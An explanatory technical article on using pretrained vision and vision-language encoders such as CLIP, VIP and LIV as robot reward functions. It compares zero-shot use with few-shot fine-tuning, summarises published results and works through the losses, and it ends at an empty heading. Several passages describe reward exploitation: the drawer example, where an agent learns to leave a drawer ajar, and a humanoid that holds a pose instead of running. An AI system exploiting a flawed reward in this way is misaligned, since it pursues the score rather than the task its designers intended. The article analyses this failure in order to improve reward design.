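# Few-shot fine-tuning or zero-shot use of pretrained encoders as robot reward functions

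## What is a reward encoder, and what do zero-shot and few-shot mean here?

A reward encoder is a pretrained neural network that scores how close a robot has come to finishing a task. It converts the robot's camera image into a list of numbers, and the score measures how well that list matches a second list representing the goal. A user can give the goal as a photograph of the finished task or, with some encoders, as a sentence such as "open the microwave". Reward encoders are useful because a robot outside a simulator has no built-in score. The two usual ways to supply one are writing a reward by hand, which is often infeasible for real-world tasks, and learning one from human feedback, which is expensive (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023, *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*).

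Zero-shot use means using a pretrained network as released, while few-shot use means first adapting it with a few examples from the robot's own setting. Both terms come from research on image classification and language models, and in robotics each covers a wide range of practices. Much depends on in-domain data, which means images, demonstrations or labels from the robot, scene and camera the reward will be used with.

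Robots can use such networks in several ways. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase the total reward. In planning, an optimiser searches over action sequences and scores their outcomes with the reward, and the robot carries out the best sequence. Behaviour cloning needs no reward. The policy learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, and the encoder only supplies the policy's input.

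The last case causes confusion because researchers often test an encoder by cloning and then recommend it for wider use. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) froze their encoder and trained cloning policies on its output, and a real robot arm learned household tasks from 20 demonstrations. This result is good evidence that the encoder works for perception but weak evidence that it works as a reward function. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) found that existing pretrained encoders were effective for perception but did not produce effective rewards when the reward was distance to a goal image.

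### How an image becomes a reward

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels with three brightness values each, so an image 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 150,528 numbers. Comparing two images pixel by pixel reveals little about their content, since a passing shadow can change more pixels than an opened door. The encoder turns each image into a much shorter vector, called an embedding, which typically has several hundred to a few thousand entries. Some models pair the image encoder with a text encoder that maps sentences into the same space, so we can compare a picture directly with a sentence.

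The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

S(image, goal) = (z · e) / (‖z‖ ‖e‖)

Here z is the embedding of the image and e is the embedding of the goal. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the simplest version of their method, Rocamonde and colleagues use this number directly as the reward, so at every step the agent receives the similarity between the current image and a sentence describing the task.

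S is the goal metric, such as cosine similarity. Ma and colleagues instead use the negative of the straight-line distance between the embeddings. The two metrics always rank images the same way when the embeddings have length one, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine, but the rankings can differ when the embeddings have unequal lengths.

An encoder's training objective determines which images it places close together. None of the four encoders most relevant to this subject was trained on robot data.

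- **CLIP.** Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs, so closeness means that a text fits a picture.
- **R3M.** Nair and colleagues trained it on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video of people going about daily activities. Training favours embeddings in which frames close in time lie close together, which match the caption of the clip, and which are sparse.
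- **VIP.** Its training data are also Ego4D videos, without the captions. Training favours embeddings whose distance to the last frame of a clip reflects the number of steps still to go.
- **LIV.** Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, started from CLIP's weights and continued on about 90,000 captioned clips of people working in kitchens. The training loss joins VIP's objective to CLIP's, so that similarity should rise during a clip towards both its final frame and its caption.

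CLIP's training doesn't take the order of events into account. A half-open door and an open one may both fit the text "a microwave with its door open", and CLIP isn't trained to score the open one higher. VIP and LIV are pretrained so that their embeddings reflect order in time, which is why their developers present them as rewards as well as encoders.

### Paying for progress

An agent that collects the similarity itself at every step earns by staying near the goal. VIP and LIV use a different scheme, the potential-based reward, which pays for the change in similarity:

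R = S(next, goal) − S(current, goal)

A step that brings the image closer to the goal earns a positive amount, and a step away costs something. Write S₀ for the similarity of the first image in an episode, S₁ for the second and so on up to Sₙ. The total over the episode is then

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) = Sₙ − S₀

In this telescoping sum, every similarity except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The total therefore doesn't depend on the route, because a detour loses similarity on the way out and regains it on the return. The step-by-step rewards help the agent find its way, but if two episodes begin in the same state, the one whose final image is closer to the goal gets the higher total reward.

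Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ with γ a little below 1, so the cancellation is incomplete. The total becomes γⁿ⁻¹Sₙ − S₀ plus a weighted sum of the similarities in between. With γ = 0.98 and an episode of 50 steps, the final image has a weight of about 0.37 and the intermediate images together have about 0.63. Reaching a high-scoring state early and staying there therefore also raises the total, though the ranking of states by S still determines which state that is.

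Ma and colleagues justify the scheme by splitting the reward into a plain distance reward and a shaping term. A known theorem shows that shaping terms of this kind leave the optimal policy unchanged, but here that means the policy that is optimal under the encoder's own distances. If the encoder places the wrong state nearest to the goal, shaping does not correct that mistake.

For example, suppose the task is to close a drawer and each embedding has only two entries. The goal photograph shows the drawer shut and the robot's arm withdrawn. In the near miss, the arm has withdrawn but the drawer is still open by a finger's width. In the true success, the drawer is shut but the arm still rests on the handle.

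| State | Embedding | Similarity to goal (1, 0) | Total reward from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Near miss | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| True success | (0.936, 0.352) | 0.936 | 0.336 |

All the vectors have length one, so the similarity to (1, 0) is the first entry. This reward would pass most informal checks, since a plot of the similarity along a successful demonstration would show it climbing from 0.6 to 0.936. But the near miss, with the drawer left ajar, scores 0.96, which is 0.024 higher than the success. An optimiser acts on that gap, so more training only makes the agent better at leaving the drawer ajar, a simple case of reward exploitation. The near miss is also closer in straight-line distance, at 0.283 from (1, 0) compared with 0.358 for the success.

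Real encoders can easily make such errors because an embedding represents the whole image, not only the drawer. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, report that occlusion can disturb the embedding, so users often have to keep the robot arm out of the camera's view. They also restrict their method to tasks that end in a salient visual change, and the last finger's width of a drawer's movement changes the image only slightly.

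To repair the ranking, an engineer can change the embeddings, the comparison or the goal. Changing the goal is the easiest. If the embedding of the true success, (0.936, 0.352), replaces (1, 0) as the goal vector, the success scores 1 and the near miss 0.997. The order is now right, but only by 0.003, and the fix required one image from the robot's own scene.

### How much in-domain information?

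Whether a method that uses that one image still counts as zero-shot depends on the definition. In strict zero-shot use, the weights are fixed and the model is given only the goal, with no in-domain examples or labels. Few-shot adaptation is any change to the reward based on a small number of in-domain examples, even if the weights stay fixed. In practice, methods fall into the following grades.

| What goes into the reward | Strict zero-shot use? |
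|---|---|
| A sentence only | Yes |
| A goal image from the same scene | Yes, because the image is the goal, though somebody had to produce it |
| A prompt chosen after looking at the environment | Disputed |
| Demonstrations shown to the model, with no training | No: few-shot, with fixed weights |
| A few demonstrations or labels as training data | No: few-shot adaptation in the ordinary sense |
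| Thousands of episodes | No: large-scale in-domain training |

Zero-shot results can depend heavily on the kind of goal given to the encoder. Cui and colleagues ranked recorded frames from a simulated kitchen by similarity to a goal and counted how many of the top 25 showed the finished task. With CLIP as the encoder, the share was 90.8% for goal images from the same simulated kitchen, 60.7% for photographs from the internet, 41.9% for drawings and 9.8% for text. Picking frames at random would have given 11.4%. None of these conditions involved any training, so the label "zero-shot" is uninformative unless the kind of goal is also stated. The percentages should not be read as robot success rates, because retrieving frames from a fixed set is easier than guiding a robot. Goal images from the robot's own scene worked best, but Cui and colleagues point out that getting one often requires a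 person to do the task first, which is the work the robot was meant to save.

Prompts are harder to classify. A sentence has to describe the task, and stating the goal is a sensible first attempt, but the zero-shot label becomes questionable when someone tries several sentences and keeps the one that works. Radford and colleagues found that careful wording, combined with averaging over many wordings, raised CLIP's classification accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets. They also acknowledge that they repeatedly checked performance on validation sets, often with thousands of examples, while developing the model, and call this "unrealistic for true zero-shot scenarios".

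Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much such hidden help can matter for language models. They selected prompts and settings using only the few training examples, without the extra held-out examples that earlier work had used. The two selection methods they tried did only marginally better than a random choice and far worse than selection on held-out examples. Their experiments concern text, but the same reasoning applies to robot reward functions. A researcher who compares five sentences on a recorded success, and keeps the one whose similarity rises most, has used that recording as a label. Choosing among task descriptions by their results in the environment is therefore not zero-shot use, though writing a description from general knowledge is.

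The environment can change too. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, using CLIP as the reward and a single sentence as the goal. The agent succeeded in 36% of trajectories with the simulator's original rendering. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. It is fair to call the encoder zero-shot, since its weights stayed fixed and the reward used no labelled examples, but the scene had been fitted to the encoder. A robot's owner can move a camera but cannot change how the surroundings look, so the 36% is the better guide to how an encoder will perform in a scene that hasn't been adapted to it. The reward can also include an optional second sentence describing the neutral state ("a humanoid robot"), with an adjustable strength, which gives the user another setting to tune.

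Demonstrations can shape a reward without any training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) use 3 to 10 trajectories to search for a better instruction for a vision-language model, so that it yields fewer false positives (rewards for success when the robot has not completed the task). The method belongs with few-shot adaptation because the reward depends on in-domain examples that someone must collect for each new task, which strict zero-shot use is meant to avoid. Some would still call it zero-shot because the weights stay fixed.

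The terms are less ambiguous once training is involved. In *ProcVLM* (2026), a reward model for robot manipulation, "fully zero-shot" means no demonstrations of the task and no adaptation of the model. "One-shot" means tuning the model on a single successful demonstration with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Other methods continue training the whole encoder, or freeze it and train only a projection head, a small network on top of it.

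### What researchers call "small"

"Small" also means different amounts of data in different papers. Ma and colleagues list fine-tuning on "small datasets" among the purposes of LIV. Their datasets contained 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks in a simulated kitchen (250 episodes), 100 demonstrations for each of nine tasks on a real robot arm, and 50,000 episodes of random actions on a simulated tabletop. In the VIP work, "few-shot" learning on a real robot means about 20 trajectories. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), which is about robot policies rather than rewards, refers to a "small amount" of task-specific data and tests 10, 30 and 50 demonstrations. So two studies may both report gains from a little in-domain data when one had a thousand times as much as the other.

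The term "few-shot" is also confusing because its unit varies. In image classification, one shot is one labelled image per class, whereas a robot demonstration is a sequence of images. Each demonstration in LIV's simulated kitchen lasts 50 steps, so 50 demonstrations contain about 2,500 images of a single task, although neighbouring frames differ very little. A reasonable upper limit for few-shot adaptation is about 50 demonstrations per task, or a comparable number of labels. LIV's simulated kitchen data are at that limit, the real-robot data exceed it, and the tabletop data belong to a different category.

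### Why freeze, and why adapt?

The case for leaving the encoder unchanged is that in-domain robot data are scarce and costly, as VIP stresses, while videos of people are abundant. If an encoder trained on such videos gave a reliable reward for any goal image, a user could set a new task by supplying a new picture, with no labelling or retraining. VIP describes a "universal" visual reward function learned entirely from data outside the robot's domain.

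Adaptation gives up some of that breadth for a better fit to one camera, one robot and one set of tasks. LIV argues that a home robot, for example, should arrive with some minimal competence and then adjust quickly to its owner's house, because what a phrase refers to depends on the rooms and objects around the robot. Rocamonde and colleagues present the absence of fine-tuning as a strength of their method, but they also describe fine-tuning for specific environments as a natural next step.

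However, having a few examples does not guarantee a better reward. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP's zero-shot classifier, built from class names alone, with classifiers trained on the same embeddings using a few labelled images. The trained classifiers needed an average of four labelled images per class to match the zero-shot one, and the number ranged from less than one to an estimated 184 across datasets. Their explanation is that a name states the concept directly, while a few examples fit many concepts. The same ambiguity arises when a reward is learned from examples. If five successful demonstrations all end with the arm on the left, they fit "the drawer is shut" and "the arm is on the left" equally well.

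CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on handwritten digits, however, was 88%, below that of a simple classifier trained on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling those digits in the pretraining data. An encoder can have the same problem with a robot's camera images if its training data contained few gripper close-ups or bare laboratory tables, and rewording the text prompt will not make up for the missing images.

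## How good is the reward from a frozen encoder with no in-domain examples?

Frozen encoders are fairly good at picking images of a finished task out of a recording, but much less reliable as rewards for a robot to learn from. Cui and colleagues tested both uses with ZeST (zero-shot task specification), the method behind the kitchen retrieval figures given earlier.

### Finding the finished task in recorded images

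ZeST scores an image in one of two ways. Raw features give the plain similarity S between the current image and the goal. Delta features compare two changes: how the robot's scene differs from its first image, and how the goal picture differs from a picture of the object before the task. Writing cos for cosine similarity, the delta score is

delta = cos(z − z₀, e − e₀)

Here z₀ is the embedding of the robot's first image and e₀ is the embedding of the "before" picture. The subtraction removes what the before and after pictures have in common, which matters when the goal photograph shows a different kitchen from the robot's.

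Suppose an embedding has three entries, for the look of the robot's kitchen, the look of the photographed kitchen, and how far the microwave door is open. As the door opens, the robot's scene goes from (10, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The photographs of the closed and open doors are (0, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 1). The raw similarity to the goal photograph rises only from 0 to about 0.01, whereas the delta similarity of the open door is 1. But a door open just a crack, at (10, 0, 0.1), also has a delta similarity of 1, because the cosine ignores the size of a change. Real embeddings don't separate these features so cleanly, but a delta score can still identify the right kind of change without measuring how complete it is.

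To get test images, Cui and colleagues ran trained policies in the simulated Franka Kitchen and added varying amounts of noise to the actions, so the recordings contain both successes and failures. Besides the share of correct images among the top 25, they computed a second measure, the dataset total variation:

DTV = (1/N) Σ | I/μ − φ/Σφ |

N is the number of images and μ is the number that show the finished task. For each image, φ is its similarity to the goal, and I is 1 if the task is finished and 0 if not. A lower value is better, and zero would mean that the finished images share all the similarity equally. Cui and colleagues added this measure because the scores of unfinished states can't be judged from the top 25.

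It only partly fills that gap. If all similarities are positive and no finished image has a share above 1/μ, the formula simplifies to 2(1 − P)/N, where P is the finished images' share of the total similarity. The result does not depend on how the rest is distributed among the unfinished images, so a near miss could score higher than every success without changing the result.

By this measure, delta features with cosine similarity worked best for image goals, and Cui and colleagues mostly used that combination afterwards. The encoder stayed frozen, but computing DTV requires knowing which images show the finished task. They therefore chose the goal metric partly using labels from the same kitchen.

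The retrieval figures given earlier came from recordings of one task at a time. When Cui and colleagues mixed the recordings of all tasks, CLIP's share of correct images fell to 77.3% for goal images from the same kitchen, 37.0% for internet photographs, 16.7% for drawings and 0% for text. They report a nearly 14-fold gain over random choice, but the chance rate is so low that the success rate can still be low after such a gain. Results also varied widely by task. With internet photographs, CLIP scored 100% for one door, 64% for the microwave, 54% for the sliding door, and 4% or less for the other three tasks.

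CLIP's lead over other encoders did not hold on real video either. On a mixed set of hand-held clips of people opening seven kinds of object, CLIP retrieved correct frames 6.0% of the time. ResNet-50, trained to classify ordinary photographs, reached 49.1%, and MoCo, trained on the same photographs without labels, reached 54.7%. Without labelled images from the robot's own setting, a user could not have known which encoder to pick.

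### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

ZeST did better in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded attempts and cannot try anything new. Cui and colleagues used the similarity scores as rewards for a decision transformer, a model that copies recorded actions but uses the reward to choose among them. With internet photographs as goals, it reached 90.8% of an expert's return, compared with 80.7% for behaviour cloning. The recorded attempts averaged 81.2%, so cloning roughly matched the average, while the similarity scores helped the agent favour the better attempts. The 90.8% applies to goal images selected for high similarity, another choice a user would have to make.

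The gain was less consistent when the agent could act for itself. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues ranked whole trajectories by their similarity scores, trained a reward network to reproduce the ranking, and used its output as the reward for training agents. With CLIP, the network ordered pairs of trajectory segments correctly 72% to 86% of the time, depending on the task. The resulting policies beat behaviour cloning in two of five tasks.

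### CLIP similarity as the only reward

Rocamonde and colleagues tested the reward harder by having agents learn through trial and error with CLIP similarity as their only reward. They began with two standard toy problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. They removed the rule that ends an episode early from both, because it leaks information about success. For example, if an episode ends when the pole falls, any reward that is always positive teaches the agent to keep the pole up. Without the rule, the agent still learned to balance the pole, but it learned to drive up the hill only after they gave the car and the mountain more realistic textures.

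In their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, each described in one sentence. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. They suspect that the robot's round feet make the one-legged pose almost impossible. They attribute the other two failures to CLIP, since a figure with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing.

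These are good results for a reward that needs only a sentence, but they are best-case results. For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, so a 100% success rate does not mean that every run succeeded. One of the authors judged the videos, counting an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The prompts were the first ones the team tried, so the successes do not depend on a search for good wording. Extra work on the prompts for the three weaker tasks brought no major improvement.

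The optional second sentence, which describes the neutral state, enters through a method called goal-baseline regularisation. Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, each scaled to length one. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. The effect is easier to see if we split the gap between s and g into a distance p along that line and a distance q at right angles to it:

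R = 1 − ½ (p² + (1 − α)² q²)

With α = 0, this equals plain cosine similarity. With α = 0.5, the sideways gap q² counts for a quarter as much, and with α = 1 it doesn't count at all. The idea is that the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" represents the kneeling, while lighting and background mostly push the embedding sideways. But the method may also discount relevant differences that the two phrases don't capture.

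The regularisation helped only in some cases. It brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, especially for smaller models, and made the reward smoother on the textured hill. But it did not fix the three weaker humanoid tasks, and larger values of α made them worse.

The size of the encoder mattered far more. Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel using rewards from four CLIP models. Agents trained with the three smaller models all scored 0%, while those trained with the largest scored 100%. They also compared each model's reward with human labels using the EPIC distance, which in this setting equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. This distance fell smoothly as model size increased and did not show where the jump from 0% to 100% would occur. A moderately good correlation with human labels therefore does not guarantee that an agent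 can learn from the reward.

### When the goal is a relation between objects

Most robot tasks involve moving objects, and plain CLIP similarity has done badly as a reward for these tasks. In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) used the product of the frozen image and text embeddings as the reward. This reward was enough to balance a double pendulum but failed for pushing one puck close to another, stacking blocks and placing one block to the right of another. They conclude that CLIP recognises which objects are in the picture but not how they are arranged.

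Their solution was to train CLIP on captions that a program wrote automatically:

1. The robot moves at random and records images, with the objects in random positions.
2. For each object name, such as "red block", a heat map shows which part of the image contributes most to CLIP's match with that name. The hottest point serves as the object's position.
3. Simple rules turn the positions into captions. If the red block's horizontal coordinate is smaller than the yellow block's, for instance, the caption states that red is on the left of yellow.
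4. CLIP's usual training method then fits the encoder to these images and captions.
5. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives 1 if the goal sentence matches the image better than a set of competing sentences, and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, agents learned all three tasks about as well as with a reward computed from the objects' true positions. The experiments used three training runs per task and restricted movement to a plane. The method needs the object names in advance and, for some relations, a camera at a particular angle. The encoder is trained on images from the robot's own scene that no person labelled, so this is not strictly zero-shot use, despite the paper's title.

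Rocamonde and colleagues argue that their approach is "significantly more sample-efficient and practical" because it avoids fine-tuning on a carefully built dataset. This is fair with respect to labels and preparation, but their humanoid agents trained for 10 million steps, which would take a real robot more than eleven days at ten steps a second. They also did not test arranging objects, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues did not test the very large CLIP model that made kneeling possible. A larger model might have handled the blocks better, but success with body poses does not show that it would.

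### Why good retrieval doesn't guarantee a good reward

Retrieval succeeds if the top few images are correct, even if the thousands below them are in the wrong order, and it never has to score states that nobody recorded. An agent trained with those scores as its reward can reach unrecorded states, and it will return to any that score well. It also needs scores that rise as it approaches the goal, or it may never get there.

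Suppose one image in 100,000 shows an unfinished state that outscores every success. A recording of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case retrieval from it would look perfect. An agent training for 10 million steps would meet about 100 of them even if it only moved at random, and it would be rewarded for returning to each one.

The experiments above include both kinds of failure. On the untextured hill, CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place, so retrieval would probably have worked, but the scores along the way were so irregular that the agent never learned the task. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found the opposite problem when they moved a blue object towards a yellow one. CLIP's score rose as it should but dropped at the closest position, so an agent following it would learn to stop just short of the goal.

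Offline reinforcement learning lies between the two. The agent stays close to recorded behaviour, so the reward only has to rank the recorded attempts, and errors on other behaviour do little harm. This helps explain why ZeST looked strongest in its offline test, and it is a reason to be cautious about offline results in general.

### Tests since 2025

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared several frozen encoders on five tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a drawer or opening a window. It used each encoder's scores as rewards for offline reinforcement learning and measured how well the scores correlated with the simulator's true reward. The table shows averages over the five tasks.

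| Frozen encoder | Correlation with true reward | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 0.41 | 38.5% |
| VIP | 0.39 | 59.4% |
| LIV | 0.07 | 47.5% |
| CLIP | −0.06 | 51.7% |
| CLIP with goal-baseline regularisation, α = 1 | −0.17 | 47.3% |

R3M's scores had the highest correlation with the true reward, but its policy had the lowest success rate. CLIP's scores were almost unrelated to the true reward, yet the policy trained on them succeeded half the time. Most likely, much of the policies' success came from the recordings rather than the reward. The comparison did not include a run with a random reward, which would have shown whether this is true.

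The ranking of the encoders also depends on how their scores are used. When Liu and colleagues used the same scores only to decide which of two recorded segments was better, and trained a reward model on those decisions, R3M rose to 60.4% and VIP fell to 51.9%. Their own model, trained on 45 other Meta-World tasks, reached 71.0%. Its training data came from the same simulator, so its lead over VIP is an early indication of what in-domain data can add, even when the data come from different tasks.

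Frozen encoders look worse when an agent learns from their reward by trial and error. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added CLIP similarity to the ordinary task reward of a simulated humanoid and compared the result with the task reward alone. The average score improved in three of five tasks that require holding a posture, rising from 257 to 654 out of 1,000 for simple balancing. It fell in three of four tasks that require movement, dropping from 648 to 15 for running. A single image cannot show a running motion, so the agent gets the most reward by holding whichever pose best matches the word "running".

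The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP. Luo and colleagues used ViT-H-14, one of the smaller models with which Rocamonde and colleagues got 0% on kneeling, and they replaced direct CLIP scoring with a learned approximation to save computing time. They were also testing CLIP as a rival to their own method. Still, using CLIP ruined the agent's performance on a task it could otherwise learn fairly well, which is worse than simply failing to help.

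For manipulation, the same study found almost no effect. Across ten Meta-World tasks, average success was 47% with CLIP and 44% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Luo and colleagues' own method also keeps its encoder frozen, but the encoder, ViCLIP, compares short videos with text, so it can register motion. The visual reward's influence weakens as the agent's behaviour comes to resemble the best-scoring attempts so far, so the task reward then mainly guides the agent. With this method, the running score rose to 749. With one fixed camera, the score ranged from 568 to 875 depending on the angle, and the best angle for running was the worst for a difficult sitting task. Picking the best camera by its results, like picking the best prompt that way, would not be zero-shot use. Luo and colleagues avoid this choice by switching between the cameras at random, although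 they did tune the strength of the visual reward.

Other recent work also uses frozen CLIP to supplement a task reward. *Reward-Zero* (2026) uses CLIP scores with a penalty for resembling the starting state, and these scores increased in 72% of the steps from one stage of a task to the next. Scoring a frame takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 2 seconds for methods that first generate a caption. Adding the scores to a hand-written reward sped up learning in simulated manipulation, but using them as the only reward would be risky because they failed to increase in more than a quarter of the steps between stages. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds a CLIP bonus scaled by how differently the image matches descriptions of good and bad states. *Preference VLM* (2025) describes plain CLIP similarity as too coarse for manipulation because it only loosely followed an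 expert's progress through a task.

Newer encoders might do better. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, worked better than CLIP as a frozen reward for training language models to write drawing programs. In *LVRPO* (2026), a frozen SigLIP 2 also gave a stable reward for image generation. Neither experiment involved a robot, and judging whether a picture fits a description is easier than judging whether a drawer is fully shut.

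For manipulation, frozen encoders are a fairly weak baseline for adaptation to beat. They give about 40% to 60% success on simple offline tasks, where some of the success is probably due to the recorded data, and CLIP adds almost nothing when an agent already has a task reward. Frozen encoders are a stronger baseline for static poses that look distinctive, provided that the encoder is large enough.

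Some researchers have since moved away from strict zero-shot encoder rewards. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) uses the visual encoder from the robot's own policy, with the final images of successful demonstrations as goals, so it depends on in-domain examples. Others keep the weights frozen but replace the encoder with a generative VLM, which answers questions about the images in text. *D&A* (2026) reports that one such system matches some reward models trained specifically for robots.

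## What does fine-tuning on demonstrations do to the encoder and to its reward?

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from the robot's own scene can turn a nearly useless language reward into one a planner can use. The clearest evidence comes from LIV, because Ma and colleagues tuned several encoders on the same data with different losses and tested each encoder both as a reward and as an input to policies. Planning improved greatly, but the gains depended heavily on the loss, and the test conditions made the tasks easier than they would be on a real robot. LIV is also the base model of FuRL, a later method that corrects the reward with success labels.

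### The VIP loss, term by term

Each fine-tuning step draws a batch of clips, calculates a loss from their embeddings and changes the encoder's weights slightly to lower that loss. LIV's loss is the sum of two parts. The first part is VIP's loss, which uses four images from each clip: the first, two consecutive later ones ("now" and "next"), and the last, which serves as the goal.

VIP loss = −(1 − γ) · mean[S(first, goal)] + log mean[exp(S(now, goal) + 1 − γ · S(next, goal))]

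The means are over the batch. S is the cosine similarity divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.98 it equals 50 times the cosine similarity. In LIV's version, a clip can start anywhere in a demonstration but always runs to the end of the demonstration.

The first term gets smaller as the first image moves closer to the goal. Minimizing it alone would map all the images of a demonstration to one point, since almost any image can be the first in a clip. The potential-based reward would then be zero everywhere.

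The second term prevents this collapse. It treats S as a value function with a reward of −1 for each remaining step, so the value of the current image should equal −1 plus γ times the value of the next image. The expression inside the exponential is the current value minus this target. It is zero when the two are equal and positive when the current image is too close to the goal compared with the next one.

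Suppose the next image has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the goal. Under the rule, the current image should be at 0.98 × 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.862, which makes the expression 0. If the current image is also at 0.90, so the step brings no progress, the expression equals 1.9. If similarity falls from 0.90 to 0.86, it equals 3.86. The exponentials of 0, 1.9 and 3.86 are about 1, 7 and 47, so the backward step counts about 47 times as much in the mean as a step that follows the rule. Most of the correction therefore goes to the places where similarity falls along a demonstration.

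If the rule held exactly, the cosine n steps before the end would be 2γⁿ − 1. It would be 0.96 one step before the end, 0.21 at 25 steps and −0.27 at 50 steps, so every step of a demonstration would earn a positive reward. But the rule is based on time, which is only a proxy for progress on the task. If a demonstrator shuts the drawer and then withdraws the arm, the withdrawal counts as progress too.

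A common alternative, time-contrastive learning, pulls together images that are close in time and pushes apart those that are far apart. VIP instead pulls together the two ends of a clip, and the step-by-step rule puts the images between them in order. In the VIP paper, Ma and colleagues trained small encoders with each loss on demonstrations of a single task, then plotted the distance to the goal over a held-out demonstration. The distance fell smoothly with VIP's loss but had many local minima with the time-contrastive loss, where an optimiser could get stuck.

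### How one repeated frame leads to CLIP's loss

VIP's loss orders images but doesn't connect them to language. The second part of LIV's loss, InfoNCE, does this, and it is also the loss used to train CLIP. Write c(goal, text) for the cosine between a clip's last image and a sentence. For each clip i in the batch, the loss is

InfoNCE = −log( exp(c(goalᵢ, textᵢ)) / meanⱼ[exp(c(goalⱼ, textᵢ))] )

LIV's fine-tuning loss adds InfoNCE to the VIP loss for image goals, with equal weights. The InfoNCE numerator contains the matching pair of sentence and last image, and the denominator averages over the last images of all the clips in the batch. If similarity to the last image rises along a demonstration, and the last image lies close to its sentence, similarity to the sentence should rise too.

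Ma and colleagues justify the sum with a short proof. They take the VIP loss with a sentence as the goal and apply it to a video that consists of the same final image over and over:

1. "First", "now" and "next" are now all the same image, so the first term becomes −(1 − γ)S, which is simply −c.
2. The expression in the exponential becomes S + 1 − γS = 1 + (1 − γ)S, or 1 + c.
3. The 1 comes out of the logarithm as a constant, leaving 1 + log mean[exp(c)].
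4. The sum of the two terms is −log(exp(c) / mean[exp(c)]) + 1, which is InfoNCE plus a constant.

On this view, CLIP's loss is a special case of VIP's in which every frame of a video is the same. But the proof depends on a substitution in step 3, where the mean has to run over final images from the whole dataset, including those with other captions. If it ran only over videos with the same caption, the denominator would contain no mismatched pairs, and the loss would no longer push wrong images away from the sentence. The contrast between captions therefore comes from how the images are sampled, not from repeating a frame. This makes little difference in practice, because LIV's training code computes InfoNCE directly over the batch.

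Ma and colleagues also use the proof to explain why equal weights work. They compared LIV with a loss that combined time-contrastive learning with CLIP's loss, and found that this loss was much more sensitive to the weighting. They tested each tuned encoder by behaviour cloning. In the kitchen, success was about 24% to 25% with a time-contrastive weight of 0.3 or more, but only 11.3% with a weight of 0.1. On the simulated tabletop, which uses Meta-World, training broke down at every weight except 0.1, where success was 14.4%, below the 19.4% of CLIP without fine-tuning. LIV's lower sensitivity is a practical advantage, since a user with a few demonstrations has little data to spare for choosing a weight. But the comparison doesn't show that equal weights are the best choice for LIV's own loss.

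### Why matching last frames isn't enough

Continuing to train CLIP with its own loss, using the last image of each demonstration and the demonstration's sentence, teaches it to match the two but does not put the earlier images in order.

The reason is visible in the kitchen data, which cover only five tasks, each with one fixed sentence. In a batch of 64 clips, about 51 of the last images therefore belong to a different task from any given sentence. The encoder can reach a low loss once it can tell an open microwave from a lit lamp. The loss uses only the last images, so CLIP still handles half-open doors poorly. But all images pass through the same weights, so each update that moves the embeddings of the last images also moves those of the earlier ones.

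Ma and colleagues plotted each frame's similarity to the goal image and to the sentence along the demonstrations, using the pretrained LIV encoder and versions tuned with CLIP's loss and with LIV's loss. Before tuning, the image and sentence curves lay far apart. After tuning with CLIP's loss, they almost coincided because the encoder now mapped the last image and the sentence to nearly the same point, but the values along the way were uneven and varied widely. After tuning with LIV's loss, both curves were almost straight and ended close together.

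These plots are weak evidence of a good reward, because Ma and colleagues made them from the same demonstrations they used for tuning. A smooth curve mostly shows that the optimiser lowered the loss. The plots also cover only successful behaviour, whereas a planner has to compare many outcomes that no demonstrator would produce.

### Planning before and after tuning

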